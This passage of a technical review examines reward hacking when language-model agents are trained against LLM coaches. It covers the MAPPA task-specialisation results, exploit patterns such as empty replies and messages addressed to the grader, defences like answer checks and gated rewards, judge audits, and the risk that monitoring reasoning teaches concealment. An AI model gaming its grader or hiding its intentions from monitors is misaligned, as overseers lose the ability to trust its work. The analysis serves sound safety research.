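| Epoch 11 | 1.40 | 1.06 | 1.17 |
| End | 1.67 | 1.02 | 0.77 |

The project's blog post, *How to finetune any multiagent system on any task*, presents exploitation as a fact, saying that nobody programmed the preference "but the agents discovered and exploited" it. The paper says only that the results suggest specialisation in regression rather than simple overfitting, and that the Data Engineer's growing score gap correlates with that specialisation.

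### Two runs out of sixteen

Classification success fell from 56.2% to 43.8%, or from nine successful runs out of 16 to seven. If every run had an even chance of success and the agents never changed, two sets of 16 runs would differ by at least two successes about 60% of the time. That figure is too high if the agents nearly always succeed at some of the four tasks and nearly always fail at others, but a difference of two runs is weak evidence either way.

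Epoch 11 also stands out partly because Li and colleagues chose it from 42 tests during training for its high success rate. Some of that peak is probably luck, as with the best checkpoints in the mathematics experiment, so some decline afterwards is to be expected.

Plots of the whole run, not just the three checkpoints, also support the case for specialisation. Classification measures peak around steps 44 to 48 and then decline, while the regression error keeps falling until step 84, which makes a pure accident less likely. But every plotted point comes from a single training run and the same six test tasks, only two of which are regression.

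Some of the reported changes also count the same failures twice. Li and colleagues' "fair" accuracy gives each failed run 0.5, the accuracy of a coin toss. It fell from 0.719 to 0.670 after epoch 11, but accuracy on successful runs stayed at 0.889, so the two extra failures account for the whole drop. Regression success didn't change after epoch 11, so the evidence that the agents were still improving at regression is the fall in RMSE from 9.5% to 8.0%.

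The score gaps don't fit the exploitation explanation well either. Averaged over the three agents, the gap was 1.15 points at the start, 1.21 at epoch 11 and 1.15 at the end. The Data Engineer's gap widened about as much while classification was improving (0.25 points) as while it was getting worse (0.27). The Analyst's gap shrank by more than half.

### Whether regression earned its higher scores

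Regression runs succeeded more often even before training. An unbiased coach would therefore still give regression a higher average score, because more of the work was good.

Suppose a fair coach gives 8 to every agent in a successful run and 4 to every agent in a failed one. With the success rates above, its average score for classification would be 5.75 at the start, 6.25 at epoch 11 and 5.75 at the end. For regression, it would be 6.5, 7.5 and 7.5. The gap would grow from 0.75 to 1.25 to 1.75, much like the Data Engineer's. So the drop in classification success may have caused the widening gap, rather than resulted from it. But this invented coach wouldn't produce the Analyst's shrinking gap, and a real coach shouldn't blame the Data Engineer for every failure.

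The successful classification runs may have deserved low scores too. In the blog post's example, the coach gives 4 out of 10 to a classifier with an accuracy of 0.89 and an F1 of 0.23, because it has mostly learned to predict the more common category. If only one patient in twenty has a stroke, a model that always predicts "no stroke" is 95% accurate but detects no strokes. By the end of training, the test runs averaged an accuracy of 0.889 and an F1 of 0.263.

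For the Analyst, the coach's prompt has different scoring rules for the two types of task. It sets a maximum score based on the quality of the predictions. For classification, that quality is measured by ROC-AUC, which is how reliably the model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

| Maximum score | Classification, ROC-AUC | Regression, RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.85 or more | Below 10% |
| 8 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 10% to 25% |
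| 6 | 0.65 to 0.75 | 25% to 50% |
| 4 | 0.55 to 0.65 | Above 50% |
| 3 | Below 0.55 | No such level |

An Analyst whose model has learned nothing can score much higher under the regression limits than under the classification limits. A classifier that guesses has a ROC-AUC of about 0.5, so its Analyst can get at most 3. A regression model that always predicts the average has an RMSE equal to the standard deviation of the values it is predicting. If house prices in a dataset have a standard deviation of 15% of their range, the Analyst could get up to 8 for predicting the average price for every house.

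These limits could explain some of the Analyst's gap, which was the largest of the three at the start. They apply only to the Analyst, so they can't explain the gaps for the Data Engineer and the Modeler. The Analyst's scores also don't affect the other two agents' returns, because MAPPA adds up each agent's scores separately.

Overfitting could also affect one type of task more than the other. By the end, the agents had attempted each training task 42 times. Li and colleagues argue that the continued improvement on regression tasks counts against simple overfitting, but the agents could have overfitted the classification tasks first. Measuring success on the training tasks would help to distinguish overfitting from neglect of classification, because overfitting should lower classification success only on new tasks, while neglect should lower it on the training tasks too.

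The two types of task have no common measure of quality, so it is hard to tell whether a gap in scores reflects better work or bias. There is no obvious way to compare an RMSE of 9% with a ROC-AUC of 0.8, for example. For the Data Engineer, however, a researcher could build matched pairs of tasks. One task could be to predict house prices, and the other to predict, from the same dataset, whether each price is above the median. The cleaning code can be nearly identical, so an unbiased coach should give it nearly the same score. A gap of a full point would be clear evidence of bias.

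### What a bonus for the task does to training

Suppose the coach really is biased and adds a bonus $b(x)$ to every score on task $x$. It seems obvious that this would train the agents to favour regression, but the agents don't choose their tasks. For a single scored action $a$, the bonus adds the following to the expected change in the agent's parameters:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[b(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)\right] = b(x)\sum_a \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(a \mid x) = b(x)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

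The probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, so their changes add up to 0, and multiplying every change by the same bonus leaves the total at 0. For the same reason, subtracting a baseline doesn't change what an agent learns on average. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) states that this holds if the baseline depends only on the prompt or other things that are independent of the sampled response.

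An invented example applies this standard result to MAPPA's setting and shows how the bonus cancels. Li and colleagues don't report this analysis. Suppose regression actions score 7 on average, classification actions score 5 on average, and a batch contains equal numbers of both, so the batch average is 6. For each type of task, the agent has a good action and a poor one, and it chooses them equally often.

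| Action | Score | Advantage over the batch average | Advantage over the type's own average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, good | 7.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Regression, poor | 6.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Classification, good | 5.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Classification, poor | 4.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

When scores are measured against the batch average, training reinforces even the poor regression action and discourages even the good classification action. The good action still becomes more likely in both types of task, because raising one action's probability lowers the other's and the two are not adjusted equally. In regression, training reinforces the good action three times as strongly as the poor one, and in classification it discourages the poor action three times as strongly as the good one. In a simple two-option model, the expected change is exactly the same for both types, and the same as it would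 be with a separate average for each type.

A preference for regression can therefore change what the agents learn only if something upsets this cancellation.

**Small batches** are one possibility, because the cancellation holds only on average, not in each update. If an agent happens to try only the poor regression action, training makes that action more likely. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed that such accidents can have lasting effects. It compared two baselines that produced equally noisy updates, using an agent that chose among three options with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. With the lower baseline, the agent quickly committed to whatever it had tried, and some of the 15 runs settled on the second-best option. With the higher baseline, the agent kept moving away from its recent choices and learned more slowly, but every run reached the best option.

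In the example above, the batch average is a low baseline for regression and a high one for classification. The agents might settle early on a workable way of doing regression and keep abandoning workable ways of doing classification. This would look like specialisation, though no agent would have gained anything by it. The baseline effect would explain slow progress on classification better than it would explain a decline. Chung and colleagues also proved their strongest results for a different training algorithm from MAPPA's.

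**Batch-wide normalisation** adds to the noise. MAPPA uses the method from *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which states that the batch's mean and standard deviation should be nearly constant when it has 1,024 or more samples. MAPPA's data science batches contained 32 attempts at 16 tasks. Each attempt includes several actions, but they all share one task and therefore one bonus. In the example, if 11 of the 16 tasks are regression, the batch average is about 6.4 and the good classification action has an advantage of −0.9. If only 5 are regression, the average is about 5.6 and the same action has an advantage of −0.1. *BASIS* (2026) argues more generally that a batch average may be a poor estimate of any particular prompt's value.

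The bonus also spreads the scores out more. In the example, the standard deviation would be 0.5 without it and about 1.12 with it. Once the scores are divided by the standard deviation, the good action's lead over the poor one is about 0.9 with the bonus, down from 2 without it. The agent would learn less from each update, but this effect is the same for both types of task, so it can't explain why one did better.

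Clipping limits how far one batch of attempts can change an action's probability. In the example, the good regression action wins because it gets a bigger push than the poor one. If both pushes reach the limit, that difference disappears. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) notes that clipping can introduce bias and that training only on fresh attempts reduces this bias. Li and colleagues describe collecting fresh attempts for each update, so clipping probably had little effect.

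A bonus for one type of task could reward agents for taking **extra turns**. According to the paper, the Data Engineer could take up to three turns, the Modeler five and the Analyst two. Because MAPPA sums the scores, a bonus of 1 point per turn adds 1 point for a Modeler that finishes in one turn and 5 for one that uses all five. The agent influences how many turns it takes, so the bonus no longer cancels. Agents would have more reason to keep working on regression tasks than on classification tasks, and the extra turns might help them fix bugs. This is speculation, but Li and colleagues could test it by checking whether turn counts rose more for regression tasks.

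The coach's bias might also depend on the action itself. If it scored code that fits regression models higher, agents could raise their scores by using such code on classification tasks, where it doesn't belong. That would fully count as exploitation, and it should be visible in the agents' scripts.

Even an unbiased coach could produce the observed pattern. Each agent uses one set of weights for both types of task, so a habit that helps with regression may make the agent worse at classification.

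One more training run could rule out several of these explanations. Hu and colleagues describe a version of their method that subtracts the average reward of all attempts at the same task before comparing rewards across the batch. This removes any constant bonus for a task. If classification still declined in a run with this version, such a bonus probably wasn't the cause.

### A coach that remembers its scores

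MAPPA's coach had no memory, so it couldn't detect that it was scoring regression tasks higher. Li and colleagues point out that it also had no information that its scores would train a model. They suggest giving a coach access to the training history so that it could check whether scoring regression 1.2 points higher was creating an imbalance.

*Agent-as-a-Coach*, which appears in the listings of the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, describes a coach of this kind. The coach keeps a memory that lasts through training and running statistics on its scores. Before it gives a score, it can take several turns to look up how it scored earlier work and check for bias towards one type of task. It also writes notes to help keep its standards consistent.

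In preliminary experiments on DSBench with three Qwen3-4B agents, performance on classification and regression tasks oscillated in opposite directions. The abstract calls this "adaptive rebalancing" and says that a coach without memory can't produce it.

The oscillation could come from the coach correcting an imbalance, by scoring classification higher when it falls behind and then switching when regression does. But a coach that switches too late could keep the two swinging without balancing them. If the correction were working, the swings would shrink over time, or performance on both types of task would rise above that of agents trained with a coach without memory. The abstract reports neither, and it gives no success rates or number of training runs, so the result shows at most that the coach's memory affected training.

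Even that is uncertain. The coach in the original experiment had no memory, yet classification still got worse after epoch 11 while the regression error fell. Agents with limited capacity might get better at one type of task and worse at the other under any coach.

If the coach notices the gap and adds a point to every classification score, the addition cancels on average, as the original bonus did. To change what the agents learn about classification, the coach would have to get better at telling good classification work from bad. Changing standards also make the scores harder to interpret, since a 7 in the tenth epoch may not reflect the same quality of work as a 7 in the first.

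A record of past scores can show the coach that regression gets more points, but not whether the agents' regression work is better. If the agents really were better at regression, a coach that evened out the averages would score classification work too high.

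## Ways to keep scores tied to correct work

The best-tested safeguard is a check on the final answer. Developers can apply it to a small share of the training problems, or use it to determine when the coach's scores count. They can also improve the coach and look for exploits before and during training, but researchers have tested these measures much less.

### Checking a tenth of the answers

Cheng and colleagues had answers to about 8,000 training problems but used only about 800 of them, chosen at random. On those problems, a correct final answer earned the agent 1 point on top of the coach's scores, which were combined using the minimum rule. On the other problems, the agent received only the coach's scores. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

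| Reward | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 79.4% | 36.8% | 41.8% | 23.3% | 60.0% | 48.3% |
| Coach only | 81.8% | 38.2% | 44.7% | 16.7% | 60.0% | 48.3% |
| Coach and a tenth of the answers | 82.6% | 37.1% | 44.1% | 20.0% | 82.5% | 53.3% |

The published average for the coach-only agent is 49.3%, but its five scores average 48.3%, so the printed figure is probably a slip.

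Nearly all of the mixed reward's lead comes from AMC 2023. That test seems to have 40 problems, so 82.5% would be 33 correct answers instead of 24. Without AMC 2023, all three agents average between 45.3% and 46.0%. The results for Qwen2.5-7B are more convincing because the mixed reward beat rewarding correct answers alone by 3.8 points on average, with gains of 4 to 5 points on four of the five tests.

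The mixed reward also kept training stable, whereas every coach-only run eventually ended in empty replies. The agent can't distinguish the tenth of problems that have an answer key from the rest, so it would lose points on that tenth if it habitually replied "Thank you".

The answer checks did not prevent collapse when other training choices were bad. When Cheng and colleagues summed the coach's scores, the mixed run collapsed at step 25, just like the coach-only run. Doubling the weight of the coach's scores also led to a collapse, though much later.

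### Rewarding reasoning only when the answer is right

A stricter method ignores the reasoning score unless the result is correct. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, trained a reward model to score an agent's reasoning about programming problems. A language model wrote improved and deliberately damaged versions of the same reasoning, and the reward model learned to prefer the better one. It gives one score for all the reasoning in an attempt, so it is closer to a judge than to a coach. The reward for attempt $i$ is

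$$R_i = R_i^{\text{format}} + R_i^{\text{out}} + \mathbb{I}(R_i^{\text{out}} = 1)\, R_i^{\text{proc}}.$$

The outcome reward $R_i^{\text{out}}$ is 1 if the program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ makes the reasoning score $R_i^{\text{proc}}$ count only if the program passes.

The next table shows the formula applied to four invented attempts at the face mask problem, without the format reward. The numbers in brackets are advantages over the group's average.

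| Attempt | Answer | Reasoning score | Reward without the gate | Reward with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound working | 12 | 0.9 | 1.9 (+0.8) | 1.9 (+1.1) |
| Nonsense that happens to reach 12 | 12 | 0.4 | 1.4 (+0.3) | 1.4 (+0.6) |
| Fluent working with a mistake | 14 | 0.9 | 0.9 (−0.2) | 0.0 (−0.8) |
| Confused working | 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 (−0.9) | 0.0 (−0.8) |

Without the gate, training hardly discourages the fluent mistake. On a harder problem where every attempt fails, training would reinforce it, because its score of 0.9 is above the group's average. With the gate, all those attempts score 0, so the agent learns nothing from them.

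Without the gate, the reasoning score approached its maximum within 50 training steps while performance on programming tests stopped improving. Weighting the reasoning score by the share of tests passed also worked less well than the strict gate. With the gate, the agent averaged 58.5% across programming benchmarks, compared with 54.9% when it was rewarded only for correct programs and 50.4% before training. It also wrote 23.4% fewer tokens on one of those benchmarks, so its gains didn't come from padding.

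The reward model picked the better reasoning in only 62.6% of 219 hand-checked pairs, where guessing would get 50%. A scorer this weak can still be useful if its scores can't give a wrong answer a high reward.

*PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar gate and found almost no gain in accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B graded each solution's reasoning as 0, 0.5 or 1, using a reference solution for comparison. An agent trained on this grade alone reached 44.0% on OlympiadBench by step 300. Its answers then grew much longer, and after step 600 its accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the grade reached its maximum despite the reference solution. Multiplying the grade by the outcome reward prevented the collapse, but the best accuracy was 46.7%, compared with 46.3% for the outcome reward alone.

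One remedy is to calculate two advantages and add them. The outcome advantage compares all attempts at a problem, and the reasoning advantage compares only the correct ones. This raised the best accuracy to 51.3%. Across five base models and six benchmarks, the method did better in 28 of 30 comparisons. It probably helps most late in training, when many groups contain only correct answers, which all get the same outcome reward. By the end of the run with outcome rewards, 69% of the samples provided no training signal.

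However, the reasoning grade can nearly cancel the reward for being right. Suppose seven of eight attempts are correct, and the judge gives six of them a 1 and the seventh a 0.5 for a minor issue. Under Tan and colleagues' formula, the seventh has a total advantage of about −2.1, close to the wrong answer's −2.6. If the judge took off the half point for brevity, training would discourage a good, concise answer. A gate stops wrong answers from gaining from the reasoning grade, but the judge's preferences still affect which correct answers training favours.

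It also gives no guidance on problems the agent never solves, where process rewards could be most useful. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by keeping the coach's scores for wrong attempts but subtracting their average, so that wrong attempts gain nothing as a group. But if the coach scores fluent mistakes higher than confused ones, the fluent mistakes still get a positive adjustment.

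### Filtering attempts instead of rewarding them

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) use the coach to choose which attempts the agent learns from. The agent makes more attempts than training needs. Among the correct ones, the method keeps those with the highest average step scores and discards solutions with only one step or too many. The method then calculates advantages from the outcomes alone.

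Ye and colleagues had a Claude model check 2,000 solutions from an untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. About 26% of the solutions with correct answers contained flawed reasoning. In one training example, the problem is to find the minimum number of weighings needed to identify a counterfeit among coins of 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The solution weighs the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins, which would be unequal even if all the coins were genuine, but it still gives the correct answer of two.

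Dropping the lower-scoring half of the correct solutions removed 66% of the flawed ones. Dropping half at random would have removed about 50%, so the filter helps but is far from precise.

The table compares average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. "Blended" means the reward included the coach's average step score. The last two columns show versions that filter only the correct attempts or both correct and incorrect attempts.

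| Base model | Outcomes only | Blended | Filter correct attempts | Filter both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Blending did worst in every row, and the agents' responses grew uncontrollably. The filter still worked with a weaker coach, but filtering both groups hurt the Llama agent, possibly because that coach came from the Qwen family and judged Llama's wrong attempts poorly.

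A Claude model found flawed reasoning in 6% of correct answers from the agent trained with filtering, compared with 8% from the agent trained on outcomes alone. The difference is small, and the Claude model can also misjudge reasoning. Filtering takes more computation, since the agent generates attempts that it never trains on. It also doesn't entirely remove the incentive to raise the coach's scores through style, because correct solutions in a style the coach scores highly are kept more often.

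### When no outcome can be checked

All these methods need a trustworthy result, and the agent's own confidence is a poor substitute. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports that an agent rewarded for correct programs reached 15.4% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Performance fell to 9.3% by step 200 when the reward was instead based on the agent's certainty about its own output.

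Partial checks are more promising. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) trains agents to write web applications and penalises particular lines when a compiler or code-checking tool reports a problem. A program can pass these checks and still do the wrong thing, but code that doesn't compile is penalised however well the agent explains it.

People could also grade a sample of the work, but each human grade covers only one attempt, whereas an answer key can check any number of new ones. With eight attempts at each of 800 problems, one pass would need 6,400 human grades, and the next pass would need 6,400 more. Cheng and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that having people grade a tenth of the problems would be enough.

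Without any of these checks, the safest way to use a coach is probably to train the agent briefly and then review its work carefully, because a rising score would be weak evidence that the work had improved.

### Tracing a result back to its cause

Li and colleagues propose a way to bring the outcome into MAPPA's scores, but they haven't tested it. They call it reward backpropagation. The coach first scores each action without knowing the result. It then starts from the result and works backwards, asking how much of it the last action explains. The unexplained part passes to the action before, and so on. The reward for action $t$ is

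$$f_t = \alpha\, p_t + \beta\, \Delta_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the original score, $\Delta_t$ is the action's share of the result, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The shares should add up to roughly the value of the whole result.

Suppose the data science pipeline fails because the Data Engineer didn't save a file, and the failure is worth −1. The original scores are 0.8 for the Data Engineer, 0.7 for the Modeler and 0.6 for the Analyst. If the coach attributes the whole failure to the Data Engineer and both weights are 1, the Data Engineer's reward falls to −0.2, while the Modeler and the Analyst keep their original scores because they didn't make the mistake.

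The subtraction is less exact than it looks in the formula. Li and colleagues describe it as the coach explaining in words what each action contributed, so the method depends on the coach correctly identifying those contributions. Language models are still unreliable at this, especially in long transcripts. The original scores also remain in the reward, so if the training system adds them up over turns, the agent could still get a higher reward by taking extra turns.

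### Giving the coach better evidence

A coach that can run code doesn't have to guess what the code does. *Reasoning Through Execution* (2024) notes that language models struggle to predict a program's result, and finds that execution feedback matters when a model searches for a correct program.

MAPPA's coach could read the output of the agents' code but couldn't run anything itself. Li and colleagues suggest giving it tools to run code and inspect files. In the stroke prediction task, a coach with these tools could have listed the columns in the Data Engineer's output and seen that two were missing. In the grid problem, if each of the 12 segments has one of two colours, there are only 4,096 colourings, and a short program could check them all. Tools help much less for judging whether an essay is persuasive or a research plan is sensible.

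Li and colleagues also suggest combining coaches from several companies. This helps only if the coaches make different mistakes. Suppose three coaches each overrate a certain kind of empty remark in 10% of cases. All three would overrate the same remark 0.1% of the time if their errors were independent, but that figure could still be close to 10% if they learned the error from similar training text.

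Averaging the scores from several coaches can hide a problem that only one of them detects. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 average 0.67. Taking the lowest score prevents this but penalises good work whenever a single coach wrongly scores it low. Choudhury's coaches all gave high scores to bad work, but they had learned from different parts of the same data, so more varied coaches might still help.

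Another improvement is to check the coach's criticisms. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that checks mathematical proofs, and a further step, called meta-verification, that checks whether the problems the model reports are real. The paper says this greatly reduced invented problems. In the dodecagon example from MAPPA, such a check might have tested whether the method the coach criticised was the better one. But it examines only the coach's complaints, so it can't catch errors the coach misses, which were the more common failure in the mathematics tests.

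Developers can also update the coach as the agent changes. DeepSeek alternated between improving the proof checker and using it to improve the model that writes proofs, and used extra computation to label harder proofs without human help. With a prompted coach, the developer can simply read recent high-scoring actions and revise the scoring instructions. If the agent has started to write empty headings, the developer can add a rule that a heading without working gets 0.

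Revisions to the rubric are easy to make but often too narrow. Cheng and colleagues found this with repetition, and Liu and colleagues found it with manipulative text. After each revision, the developer should rescore a fixed set of old actions to see whether a change in scores comes from the rubric or the agent.

### Auditing a judge before training

A developer could look for flaws in the judge before training starts, but it may have many that the agent never discovers. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether they could predict which flaw an agent would exploit first.

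They studied 14 kinds of worthless answer to mathematics problems, such as near-empty text, gibberish, unsupported claims of correctness and messages addressed to the grader. For each kind, they measured two things. The *false-positive rate* is how often the judge accepts an example as correct, over 471 problems. The *propensity* is how often the agent produces such an answer before reinforcement learning, based on 4,000 samples. Multiplying them gives the *exposure*:

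$$E = N \times \text{propensity} \times \text{false-positive rate},$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts in each training step, here 256. If the agent writes one kind of worthless answer in 2% of attempts and the judge accepts 60% of them, the exposure is about 3.1 rewarded answers per step. Another kind might fool the judge 90% of the time but appear in only 0.4% of attempts, for an exposure of 0.9. An audit of the judge alone would flag the second kind, but the agent gets far more rewards for the first.

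The 1.5-billion-parameter agent wrote only 19 such answers by itself in 174,760 attempts, so Lyu and colleagues mixed examples into a short round of fine-tuning, in amounts that varied between runs, before training agents against seven judges. An agent exploited its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The table shows how well each measure predicted this. The last column gives the probability, calculated from 24 of the runs, that a measure ranks an exploited pattern above an unexploited one.

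| Measure | First exploit named correctly | Exploited pattern ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate | 6 of 12 runs | 0.937 |
| Propensity | 2 of 12 runs | 0.847 |

A judge's ordinary accuracy predicted exploitation worse than guessing (0.379), since the more accurate judges tended to be exploited more. The false-positive rate alone already separated dangerous patterns from harmless ones well, so exposure mainly helps identify which exploit comes first.

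In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues mixed in only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs for which exposure and one of the other two measures gave different predictions, and they recorded their predictions before training. The predictions based on exposure were correct in all six runs.

Knowing the first exploit doesn't make the judge safe. In another four runs, the researchers blocked one pattern with a rule, and exposure predicted the first exploit in three of them. In the two runs where they blocked the pattern that the agent had originally exploited, the agent exploited another one only 10 or 20 steps later than before. In other runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often replaced the first. Exposure can't predict these later changes because training has changed the agent's propensities by then.

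Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the untrained agent had solved once or twice in eight attempts. Because few attempts at these problems earn a reward, each accepted exploit had an advantage about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems. A developer could therefore lower the risk by starting with problems the agent can often solve, though it has the least to learn from those.

The study used one small agent, planted the exploits, and tested judges that compared a final answer with a reference. A similar audit of a coach would sample the agent's actions, find those the coach scores much higher than a careful check would, and multiply their frequency by their advantage. The advantage matters because the same scoring error can lead to different exploits depending on whether the scores are summed or their minimum is taken.

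Rare exploits would still go undetected. At the natural rate Lyu and colleagues found, 4,000 samples would contain, on average, fewer than one worthless answer of any kind. Their runs lasted 300 steps, but the exploit in Liu and colleagues' experiment took at least 700 steps to emerge.

### Monitoring during training

The most informative comparison during training is between the coach's score and the agent's accuracy on problems outside the training set. The checks in this table help interpret it.

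| What changes | What it probably means |
|---|---|
| Score and held-out accuracy both rise | The agent is improving |
| Score rises, accuracy stays flat | The agent is learning style, or the problems are too hard for it |
| Score rises, accuracy falls | The agent is exploiting the coach |
| Almost every attempt gets the top score | The coach no longer distinguishes good work from bad |
| Rewording lowers the trained agent's scores much more than the untrained agent's | Some of the gain comes from wording |
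| Responses grow, accuracy doesn't | The agent is padding its work |
| Responses shrink, accuracy holds | The agent is working more concisely |
| Responses shrink, accuracy falls | The agent is skipping steps or giving empty replies |
| Tool calls increase, results don't | The agent may be making calls for their reward |

The held-out test needs enough problems to distinguish a real change in accuracy from chance. If an agent attempts each problem once and solves half of them, the standard error of its score is about 9 percentage points with 30 problems and about 2 with 500. A five-point fall on a short competition exam could easily be chance.

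The evaluator also has to be independent of the coach. Where no answer key exists, developers often use another model as the evaluator. *BoT-GRPO* used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for training rewards and Claude Opus 4.6 for evaluation. The evaluator saw only the prompt and pictures of the finished web pages, which prevented the agent from influencing it with comments in the code. But both models come from the same family and may favour the same designs, so a model from another company or a panel of users would be a stronger check.

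Response length can give an early warning. In Tan and colleagues' run with the judge's grade alone, responses started to grow about 300 steps before accuracy crashed. In Cheng and colleagues' run with doubled coach scores, the warning came only a few steps before the collapse. The researchers saved checkpoints every 50 steps, so a developer who relied on those would have missed it. Length, repetition and the share of truncated answers take little compute to measure, so developers can record them at every step.

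Shorter responses aren't always a good sign. *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an early experiment that gave higher rewards to shorter reasoning. The agent left its reasoning empty and guessed the answer.

Rewording helps detect a reward for style, as in the run where 43% of the gain disappeared. It would probably have missed the agent that gave every problem the same empty opening sentence, since any paraphrase of that sentence would also contain no mistakes. Someone still needs to read a sample of the highest-scoring attempts.

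Li and colleagues recommend tracking response length and tool use, but neither shows whether the tool calls are useful. A researcher could test this by removing a call's result and letting the agent continue. If the agent reaches the same answer just as often, the call probably contributed little.

These measurements also stop being independent of the reward if a developer adds them to it. An agent penalized for long answers will write shorter ones, and the developer can no longer use length to tell whether it is padding in other ways.

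### Whether the coach should read private reasoning

Many agents write private reasoning before they act or answer. MAPPA's coach reads this reasoning, which gives the coach much more to score. In an example from *ReCode*, an agent has to check whether a number is a perfect square. Its reasoning never considers negative numbers, and its program passes the basic tests but fails a stricter set. A coach that read the reasoning could notice the omission even if the program passed all the available tests.

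The disadvantage is that the agent then learns to write reasoning that gets high scores from the coach. The run without the gate in *ReCode* is an example, since Fan and colleagues scored only the private reasoning. Once the agent writes for the score, a developer can no longer learn much from the reasoning about how the agent works. Training against a monitor can also teach a model to conceal its intentions, a risk Baker and others raised in a 2025 paper that Ye and colleagues cite.

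DeepSeek's experience with scoring only final summaries shows that hiding the reasoning from the coach doesn't prevent reward hacking. Training can also still affect the hidden reasoning, because an attempt's advantage usually applies to everything the agent wrote in that attempt.

Hiding the agent's private reasoning from the coach removes the direct reward for reasoning that sounds good. For agents with tools, the coach can often score actions without it, since it can read the code, the tool results and any explanation meant for other agents. Developers can then read a sample of the private reasoning to monitor the agent, without rewarding it based on what they find. In mathematics, the coach may be left with little more than a final answer, so a developer who needs to score the reasoning can ask the agent for a separate written solution and score that instead.
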